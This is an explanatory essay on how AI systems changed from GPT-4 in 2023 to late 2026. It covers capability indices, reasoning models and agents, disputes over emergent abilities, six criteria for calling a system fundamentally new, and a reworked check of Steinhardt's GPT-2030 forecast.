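# How different AI systems will be by 2030 compared with 2023, and what would make them fundamentally new

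## AI systems in 2023 and where they stand in late 2026

Forecasts about AI in 2030 usually start from the systems of 2023. The most capable of these was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and offered through its chatbot, ChatGPT. GPT-4 is a language model, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) trained to predict text and then trained further to carry out requests. The leading systems of late 2026 are still language models, but people now use them for work that nobody would have given GPT-4. The extent and causes of this change provide a baseline for judging claims about the next four years.

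### GPT-4

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text such as common words or fragments of rarer ones. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) outlines how the model was trained. GPT-4 first learned to predict the next token in documents, some from public sources such as the internet and some licensed. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge alternative answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This second stage turns a document predictor into a system that responds to requests. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the make-up of its data and its training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations,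 or FLOP, used in training), citing competition and safety. Outside estimates put the compute at roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Forecasters care about this number because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

The tasks GPT-4 did well could be finished in a single exchange with the user. It passed exams written for people, wrote short programs from descriptions, and drafted letters that needed little editing. After each answer, the user decided what to do next.

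GPT-4's weaknesses came largely from the same design. Training favoured likely text, and an invented citation can look as likely as a real one, so GPT-4 produced both in the same confident tone. Because the network's internal numbers stayed fixed after training, its only memory of a conversation was the text in front of it, up to about 8,000 tokens in the standard version, and nothing carried over to the next conversation. Errors also accumulated over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot detect its mistakes will finish a hundred steps without error only about 37% of the time. GPT-4 by itself could only write text, so a person had to run any program it wrote and paste back the error message. Within weeks of its release, enthusiasts automated this with software such as Auto-GPT, which ran the model in a loop, but the runs tended to drift off task or get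 stuck.

### Measuring the distance from GPT-4

Researchers normally compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Most benchmarks reach saturation within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. After that, they no longer distinguish good models from better ones. GPT-4 would score near zero on a test hard enough for a 2026 model, and the 2026 model would get nearly full marks on a test suited to GPT-4.

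The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its statistical method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. GPT-4 and a 2026 model may share no informative test, but they can be compared through models from the years between, which share some tests with each. The June 2026 edition drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

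Each model receives a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them in one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. A fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the published scores, without using release dates or training compute.

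Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum, and only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in the edition of Epoch AI's index published in September 2026, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and 125.8 in another edition. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship that month, scored 167. In November Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model, and the data-visualisation site Globaia, working from Epoch's data, now gives 122 for GPT-4 and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable because each edition refits all the models. The older figures put GPT-6 Astra about 41 points above GPT-4, and the newer ones put Claude Fable 5.2 about 52 points above it. Part of the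 difference between these gaps comes from using a newer AI model in the second comparison. The rest may come from the refitting or from a mix-up of GPT-4 versions, since the September table gave the June 2023 revision a score of 121.9.

Either distance is large. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model that OpenAI offered alongside GPT-4 in mid-2023, was 13 points below GPT-4 in the September table, and the frontier has since risen by about three times that gap. By the formula, a model at 122 should score about 13% on WeirdML and under 1% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 174 should score about 91% and over 99%.

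The index shares the flaws of the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which inflates its score, and a specialised model can rank low despite being excellent in its own field.

### What changed after 2023

Most of what a user would notice comes from three changes: models now reason before answering, agents use tools, and models do much of the coding at AI companies.

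Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it largely on problems whose answers can be checked, especially in mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the approaches that led to correct ones. The trained model gives better answers when it uses more computation at answer time, which was hardly true of GPT-4.

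Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually clean comparison of a language model before and after reasoning training. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, in December 2024, and a month later it released R1, which it had made by training the same base network to reason. In the September 2026 table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. That gain of 6.6 points is slightly more than the 6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for non-reasoning models as a group. Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier since the first reasoning models is 14 points a year.

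Reasoning may not explain all of the faster pace, though. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, and noted only that it roughly coincided with reasoning models and a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning. The index may also overstate how broad the acceleration is. Most of the long-running measures cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

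An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a web search or a command to run a program. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next instruction. Because the model sees results at every turn, the system can catch some of its own errors, which the hundred-step task above did not allow for. Auto-GPT used the same loop in 2023, and agents have improved since then because the models inside them have. By April 2026, agents completed about half of tasks that take a skilled person roughly 17 hours, according to figures from the evaluator METR that Globaia reproduces.

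OpenAI listed mostly routine office tasks as uses for GPT-6 Astra: filling in online forms, updating customer records, researching a subject on the web, and installing and testing software. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, had scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

Programming suits agents especially well because a coding agent can read and edit the existing files, run the tests and use any failures to revise its work without waiting for a person. Anthropic claims that AI supervised by engineers now writes more than 90% of the company's code, according to StartupCafe's *Anthropic lansează modelul AI Fable 5.2*. That figure measures the volume of code, so it is little evidence of who chose what to build, and it does not by itself show that research goes faster. However,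 after an inquiry inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace.

### The newest models

The lead changed hands repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. In November Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol. The scores then stood at 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for the new Astra and 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). (This index has its own scale, unrelated to Epoch's.)

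The fall in cost is at least as striking as the scores. Mynavi News reported that Sol scored 57 points, the same as September's GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. The price of that level of performance had fallen by more than four-fifths in about ten weeks. GPT-4's level of performance had also become cheaper long before. In August 2025, GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 15 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

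Anthropic built Fable 5.2 for jobs that take hours or days, and the model can take in a million tokens at once, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. In one demonstration, the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days, and they produced a prototype operating system with drivers, windows and an installer. In another, 1,000 agents took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes both demonstrations, which Anthropic chose to showcase the model.

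OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, focuses on spreadsheets, slides and legal documents. It includes one figure on reliability, which was a weakness of GPT-4. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) noted that, on a test using real spreadsheets and financial reports, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. An employer would find that useful but would still want someone to check the rest.

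Models do worse on tests of whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the results. When the benchmark appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, from June 2026, succeeded on 15.8%. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee.

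The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one person's judgement of one model, but if right, it would help explain how systems with such high benchmark scores can fail at ordinary assignments.

Training compute is the hardest part of the comparison to fill in. Globaia estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet still treats a publicly announced training run above 10^27 FLOP as something to watch for. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's estimated level would have passed that threshold in 2025, so the largest recent runs are either undisclosed or smaller than the trend implies. Spending is easier to trace. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, including uses other than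 training, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

| | GPT-4, 2023 | Frontier models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, editions before November 2026 | 125.8 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, November 2026 figures | 122 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Training compute | Undisclosed; outside estimates near 2 × 10^25 FLOP | No publicly announced run above 10^27 FLOP |
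| Typical use | One request and one answer: a letter, an explanation, a short program | A delegated task of many steps: research, office documents, changes to a large body of code |

One could fairly describe an agent of late 2026 either as GPT-4 with better training, more computation per answer and a set of tools, or as the first software to which people can hand a day's work. The index can't be used to choose between these descriptions, because any new ability appears in it only as more points. Forecasts for 2030 raise the same question of whether the change is one of degree or of kind. Frontier systems may have advanced by several more steps like those since 2023, handling longer tasks with fewer errors. Or a system may have appeared that GPT-4's successors so far do not resemble, such as one that keeps learning from its own work after release.

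## What would make an AI system fundamentally new

AI researchers have no agreed test for a fundamentally new system. People who argue about the question use at least six criteria, and they often leave unsaid which one they have in mind:

1. Scale: an increase in quantity, such as training compute, has produced a change in kind.
2. Internal organisation: the network has reorganised itself in a way that permits a simpler description of how it works.
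3. Human level: the system has reached a threshold set by what people can do.
4. Way of operating: the system works differently, for example by acting alone for long periods or by learning after release.
5. Construction: developers have used a new architecture (the layout of the network) or a new training method.
6. Effect: the system has changed the economy or society on a very large scale.

A system can meet one of these and fail the other five.

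### Changes in kind that come from scale

The slogan for the scale criterion comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the idea to AI in a 2022 essay, defining emergence as qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale. The change can be sharp, as when slight warming melts ice, or gradual. For example, a growing town comes to support a baker, then a lawyer, then a heart surgeon, with no clear point at which it becomes a different kind of place.

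Steinhardt's earlier commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, describes how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gained the ability to do arithmetic over a 30-fold increase in model size, although nobody had programmed it to add. He estimated that new abilities had taken between six months and five years to go from first signs to being everywhere. If that holds, some abilities that people take for granted in 2030 may show no signs today, and a forecaster who only extends current trends would miss them.

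This criterion is hard to apply because nobody has said how different behaviour must be to count as different in kind. Wei, Tay and colleagues proposed a narrower test in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They added that better training data can make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

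### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of examples from published results. Typically, scores stayed near random guessing as training compute grew, then climbed well above it. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. On a benchmark covering 57 subjects, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, but models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

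A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to how benchmarks score answers. If an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is roughly p^L. A smooth rise in p then looks like a sudden jump when the benchmark gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

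They tested this in several ways. First, they rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting the tokens that would need correcting, and the leap became a steady improvement. Next, they wrote many more test problems and found that small models that had seemed incapable did slightly better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules: exact match with the right answer, and multiple choice with all the credit for the top-ranked option. Finally, they produced sudden "abilities" in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

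Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that exact-match scoring could disguise small compounding gains as emergence. They thought this explanation was incomplete because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice rather than having to get a chain of tokens right. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice scoring gives no credit to a model that puts 49% probability on the right option and 51% on the wrong one. When they gave LaMDA credit for the probability it put on the right option, its jumps disappeared too.

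The same arithmetic explains why errors build up over long tasks, as they did for GPT-4. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^20.

| Success per step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
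| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |

If a model's success rate on each step of a 20-step task rises from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 12% to 82%, assuming the steps are independent. A forecaster who tracks the per-step rate would call this progress smooth, because that rate has risen by nine percentage points and the whole-task rate can be calculated from it.

Someone delegating this work cares about the middle column. Suppose the task takes a person 60 minutes and checking the model's result takes 10. At 12% success, delegating takes about 63 minutes on average, because the person usually checks the result and then does the job anyway. At 82%, it takes about 21 minutes. The model has gone from useless to very useful for this job, and the person delegating it could reasonably call that a new ability. The two readers agree on every number in the table but disagree about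 which column "ability" refers to.

The right-hand column is a rough version of the time horizon, a measure that many forecasts rely on. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. Agents can do better than the formula by correcting their mistakes, or worse if an unnoticed mistake ruins every later step.

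*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) reports the same pattern in trained models. Scores jumped on items with several fields that all had to be correct, and rose gradually on items with one field.

It is less clear how much this helps forecasters. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded from the result that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was more cautious. It pointed out that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, and that Schaeffer and colleagues found their smooth measures only after others had found the jumps. CSET gave planning a biological attack as an example of a task with no obvious smooth measure. The 20-step formula is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster already knows what the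 steps are.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has partly revived the idea that models can change suddenly, though the evidence comes from small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. It used Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved at many points in training. The experiment covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), with ten training runs per size that differed in their random starting values. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the text.

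Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct token, a continuous measure of the kind Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. It stayed close to zero, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same moment, several attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to draw on, learned useful patterns such as looking back to the previous token or copying. To test whether these patterns caused the jump, the researchers imposed them on the copy saved just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance.

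The models learned the sequence task at random times. Some small models never learned it, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. An ability can therefore appear suddenly in each run and still become steadily more likely as models grow.

Two more studies found abrupt change on continuous measures. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) describes grammatical abilities that improved at different points in training while the model's overall prediction error fell smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that appeared on several measures at the same time.

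These findings contradict Schaeffer and colleagues less than they seem to, because the Pythia experiments followed individual models through training, whereas the dispute of 2022 and 2023 was about finished models of different sizes. The largest Pythia model in the experiment also has about 1/400 of GPT-3's parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), from October, still presents it as contested whether new abilities appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under changes to the scoring rule, test items and prompt, and if someone can identify the mechanism.

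### A simpler description of the network

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) contends that this argument is about the wrong thing. Drawing on the study of complex systems, it reserves "emergence" for a reorganisation of a system, abrupt or gradual, that allows a new, usually shorter description that predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. For example, an engineer can work out how water moves through a pipe from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, without tracking every molecule.

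They give five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold in a genuine case:

- Scaling: adding more generic parts leads to a new internal organisation with a simple description.
- Criticality: a rapid change, like the melting of ice, brings in the new organisation.
- Compression: the system itself uses a condensed internal model to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds an internal "alphabet" in which it can encode regularities.
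- Generalisation: what it acquired on one task serves it on different ones.

This is a much harder test than a jump in a score. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program can go from useless to working perfectly when someone adds its final control loop, even though nothing has emerged. Language models pose a further problem because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Training may have programmed an ability into the network piece by piece, without forming a compact internal model.

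A network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello comes closer to passing. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues treat this as only a possible example, because a later study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. They judge the evidence for language models in general to be incomplete.

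Some later work is closer to what they ask for. The attention patterns in Pythia give a short description of how a model solves a task, and experiments showed that the model uses these patterns to solve it. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports that internal representations of legal reasoning had 45% fewer dimensions and were about ten times less tangled in models with 70 billion parameters than in models with 8 billion. This would mean that representations reorganise as models grow, but the evidence comes from a single preprint and covers one kind of reasoning.

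Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few concepts that can be adapted by analogy. Calculators have beaten people at arithmetic for decades, but nobody calls them intelligent. By this standard, a system in 2030 could outperform office workers on most of their tasks and still lack emergent intelligence if it relied on a large collection of narrow abilities.

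The criterion is hard to apply in practice because someone has to look inside the network and understand it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for doing this, reports that the methods explain only a fraction of what models do. In one of its examples, researchers explained in 2023 how small networks carry out a type of algebra. Another group found that explanation incomplete in 2024 and offered a different one, and in 2025 a third group found both incomplete. Frontier models are far larger, and outsiders often have no access to their parameters.

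### Thresholds set by human ability

One way to judge AI systems without looking inside them is to compare them with people. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme for this called Levels of AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the scheme separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it covers). The performance grades start at about the level of an unskilled person, then rise through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The top grade, "superhuman", is for systems that outperform everyone.

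The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, objects that such descriptions are too abstract to measure. Its AI Capability Indicators cover nine areas of human ability, including language, social interaction and creativity, with five levels in each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving information in a search engine, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD intends the levels to mark "clear qualitative differences", so the indicators are one of the few attempts to define a change in kind in advance. Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a definition of human-level general intelligence.

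The scales rely a good deal on judgement. Many of the higher levels have no formal test, so experts estimate where AI stands. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with specialists. It finalised its published ratings in November 2024, two months after the first reasoning models came out, so they are of little use for judging current systems.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a score instead of levels. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, each worth up to 10 points, following a standard psychological model of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Reasoning on new problems accounted for seven of the 30 points gained. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information.

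A single total hides this unevenness. A system could score 90% on the scale and be unable to remember anything from one day to the next, which would disqualify a person from most jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that a model with such an uneven profile fails the definition, which requires parity across the whole range. The same model might meet a definition based on economically valuable work.

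A more basic objection to measuring AI against people is that human level is only one point on a scale, so a system that moves from slightly below it to slightly above it may have changed very little. The OECD distinguishes systems that do what people do, only faster or more accurately, from systems that do things no person can. It calls the second group qualitatively superhuman, and its scales do not yet cover them.

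### How a system works and how developers build it

Some researchers think the important change would be initiative. A secretary and a search engine can both find a phone number, but only the secretary will notice that it is out of date and get the new one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) include among the common definitions of AGI a system that can form and pursue complex goals in many fields without people specifying the methods. They note that Levels of AGI also has a scale for autonomy. Learning after release would be another new way of operating, and tests of continual learning could show whether current systems can do it.

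Users can directly observe how a system operates, which is an advantage of this criterion. However, a system can operate in a new way long before it is useful. By this criterion, the Auto-GPT of 2023 was as new as the agents of 2026 that can work for a day. Autonomy also depends on permission, so the same model becomes less autonomous if a company requires a person to approve every action.

Changes in construction are easier to date, because developers know when they have changed an architecture or a training method, and they sometimes announce it. But a new ability may not require a new design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the problem was its design, which reads text in one direction only, and proposed a model of similar size that reads in both. Wei and colleagues report that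 Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same one-directional design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

That episode is a reason to be wary of claims that an ability requires a new architecture, but some of those claims may still be true. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks, a different architecture learned the relevant pattern about ten times better than a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Whether a method works can also depend on scale, so one that looks worthless in one generation of models can be a breakthrough in the next. Wei and colleagues report that training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also helped only larger models, starting at around 10^23 FLOP of training compute.

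### Effects on the world

Economists and many policy researchers care more about an AI system's effects on the world than about what kind of system it is. "Transformative AI", a term from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters often take this to mean economic growth ten times faster than before, or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work.

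Economic growth is measurable, but it arrives late and has many causes. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people deploy it widely, and society changes measurably. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster, so AI may not take as long. Even so, a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

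The criterion can also wrongly count a system as new. If a model of today's quality became cheap enough to use everywhere, it might change the economy a great deal without being a new kind of system.

### Reasoning models and agents under the six criteria

Reasoning models and agents are the two strongest candidates so far for something new since GPT-4. The table applies each criterion to both.

| Criterion | Reasoning models | Agents |
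|---|---|---|
| Scale | Partly. Written-out reasoning helps only above a certain scale, but developers also changed the training | Partly. The loop became useful as models improved, through better training as well as scale |
| Internal organisation | Not established | No for the loop, which is ordinary software outside the network; not established for the models inside |
| Human level | No. GPT-5 reached 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, with large gains in reasoning | No. Agents still fail most freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index |
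| Way of operating | Slightly. The model computes for longer, but the user still sends a request and gets an answer | Yes for working alone over many steps; learning after release remains in question |
| Construction | Yes for the training method; the architecture can stay the same | Mostly no. Auto-GPT had the same basic design in 2023 |
| Effect | No change on the scale of the industrial revolution | No change on that scale, though agents have altered programming at AI companies |

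The strongest case for calling reasoning models fundamentally new is based on how they are built, since DeepSeek's R1 differs from V3 in using a new training method. To a user, though, R1 was a chatbot that took longer and made fewer mistakes. The case for agents is based on what people can use them for. Their basic design is old, but delegating a day of work to GPT-4 was impractical.

Whether AI has become fundamentally new, and when, therefore depends on the criterion. Someone who studies training methods could date the change to September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Someone who studies how people use AI would have to pick a point in a gradual improvement in reliability, and an economist looking for faster growth would say the change hasn't happened yet.

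People who favour different criteria could more easily agree that a system was fundamentally new if it kept learning from its own work. Such a system would operate differently from the models of 2023, might well need a new training method, and would fill the largest gap in GPT-5's score for general intelligence. People could still disagree about what was happening inside the network or how soon it would affect the economy.

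## The view that larger language models become a different kind of worker

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, published three months after GPT-4 came out, Steinhardt (2023) forecast the leading language model of 2030, which he called GPT-2030. He doubted that it would be "GPT-4 but a bit better" and expected it to do some intellectual work better than people can. It would also have advantages that no human worker has, because its owner could run a million copies, pay to make them faster, and share what any one copy learned with all the others.

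Steinhardt argued that people tend to forecast by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates change in a fast-moving field. He called this a zeroth-order forecast. A first-order forecast extends the field's recent rate of progress, then adjusts for reasons to expect a slowdown or a speed-up. For example, Google's Minerva model had reached 50% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, after a rise of more than 30% in one year. A zeroth-order forecaster would picture a model that solves somewhat more of these problems. A first-order forecaster would expect models to solve nearly all of them within a few years and would start thinking about harder mathematics.

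He predicted five properties. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of his estimates, and he warned that they were probably too narrow.

- Skills: better than people at coding, hacking and mathematics, and possibly at designing proteins.
- Speed: 5 times the human rate of thought (range 0.5 to 20).
- Copies: enough computing power to do 1.8 million years of human work (range 0.4 to 10 million).
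- Shared learning: about 2,500 human-years of learning a day.
- New kinds of data: training on material such as molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images and brain scans, which could give the model concepts that people lack.

Steinhardt based his predictions about skills on rates of improvement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for an AI scoring 80% on APPS, a hard set of programming problems, was 2027. Steinhardt thought this score would beat all but the best human programmers. He expected hacking to improve along with coding, partly because models can search huge amounts of code without becoming less thorough. In mathematics, he gave a 50% chance that GPT-2030, given five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, would prove more of them than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and prove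 them faster than most of the faculty.

He saw no reason for progress to stop at human level. Evolution prepared people for tasks like recognising what happens in a video, but not for algebra. A model that matches people at the first kind of task will probably be far ahead of them at the second.

### How many years of work a training run could buy

An organisation that has trained a model still has the computers it used. Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* therefore uses GPT-3 to work out how much thinking a finished model could do with the same amount of computation that went into training it.

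GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Each forward pass, meaning one run of the network to produce one token, takes 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP. The training budget would therefore pay for

3.1 × 10^23 / 3.5 × 10^11 ≈ 9 × 10^11 forward passes.

Steinhardt converted passes into years using an estimate that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. Someone thinking at that rate for a year without a break would get through 500 × 525,600 tokens, or roughly 260 million. Dividing 9 × 10^11 by that number gives about 3,400 years.

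Steinhardt next estimated how much compute a training run would use in 2030. An extrapolation from more than 500 past models gave 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and Metaculus forecasters gave 2.3 × 10^27. He took the geometric mean, 1.0 × 10^28, which is about 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute.

The amount of work grows more slowly than that because a larger model also takes more compute to run. Training on one token takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so the compute used for training could instead run about three passes for every token of training data. The work therefore grows in proportion to the data. Under DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, developers should enlarge the model and its data in equal proportion to use training compute well. Each then grows with the square root of compute, so 33,000 times as much compute allows about 180 times as much work.

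GPT-3 is also a poor starting point because it was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A model a quarter of the size, trained on four times the data, would have made better use of the same training computation and needed a quarter as much computation to run. Adjusting for this multiplies the total by 4.

Finally, Steinhardt allowed for a shortage of text. If the supply of good text set a hard limit, the growth factor would be 8 instead of 180. If developers generated their own training text, which would take a lot of computation, the factor could reach 300, though his central guess was 100.

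| Step | Calculation | Human-years of work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 × 10^11 passes at 500 tokens a minute | 3,400 |
| Growth in compute by 2030 | × 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's size | × 4 | 2.5 million |
| Shortage of text | 100 in place of 180 | 1.4 million (Steinhardt gives 1.8 million) |

The arithmetic in the last line is slightly off. Multiplying 3,400 by 4 and by 100 gives 1.36 million, and reaching 1.8 million would take a growth factor of about 130 rather than 100. The error hardly matters given the range of 0.4 to 10 million.

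The choice of unit matters much more. The rate of 380 words a minute describes thought that comes in short bursts of a few words. Written out in full sentences, the same thought would run to about 4,200 words a minute, according to the study Steinhardt used. On that measure, 1.8 million years falls to about 160,000, and a model at "5 times human speed" thinks at less than half the human rate. Steinhardt also conceded that models are wordy, so each of their words conveys less than a person's.

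His years, however, count every hour, including nights and weekends. In *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, rosehadshar (2024) converted them into 40-hour weeks and found that matching the total in 2.4 months would take about 40 million people, which is close to Germany's whole labour force of around 44 million.

As of late 2026, his figure for training compute looks conservative. If compute has kept growing fivefold a year from GPT-4's level, the largest training run will pass 10^28 FLOP in 2027, though no company has publicly confirmed that growth rate.

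### Speed

In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, close to the human rate of thought, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 1,200. Steinhardt took these figures from a simple test that timed the models as they counted upwards. Larger models are slower. In the Pythia family, a model ten times the size ran at about a quarter of the speed. Better chips and software make models faster, and so does commercial pressure, at least until models write faster than anyone can read. After many hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very unsure how these effects would balance, but he settled on a forecast of 5 times human speed.

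A developer can also make each copy faster by accepting less total output. Splitting the calculation for each token across many more chips finishes it sooner but uses each chip less efficiently. In Steinhardt's formula, one copy that runs k² times faster replaces k³ ordinary copies. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 ordinary ones, and its speed rises from 5 to 125 times human speed. Total output falls to a fifth, because the same chips now do the work of 25 ordinary copies instead of 125.

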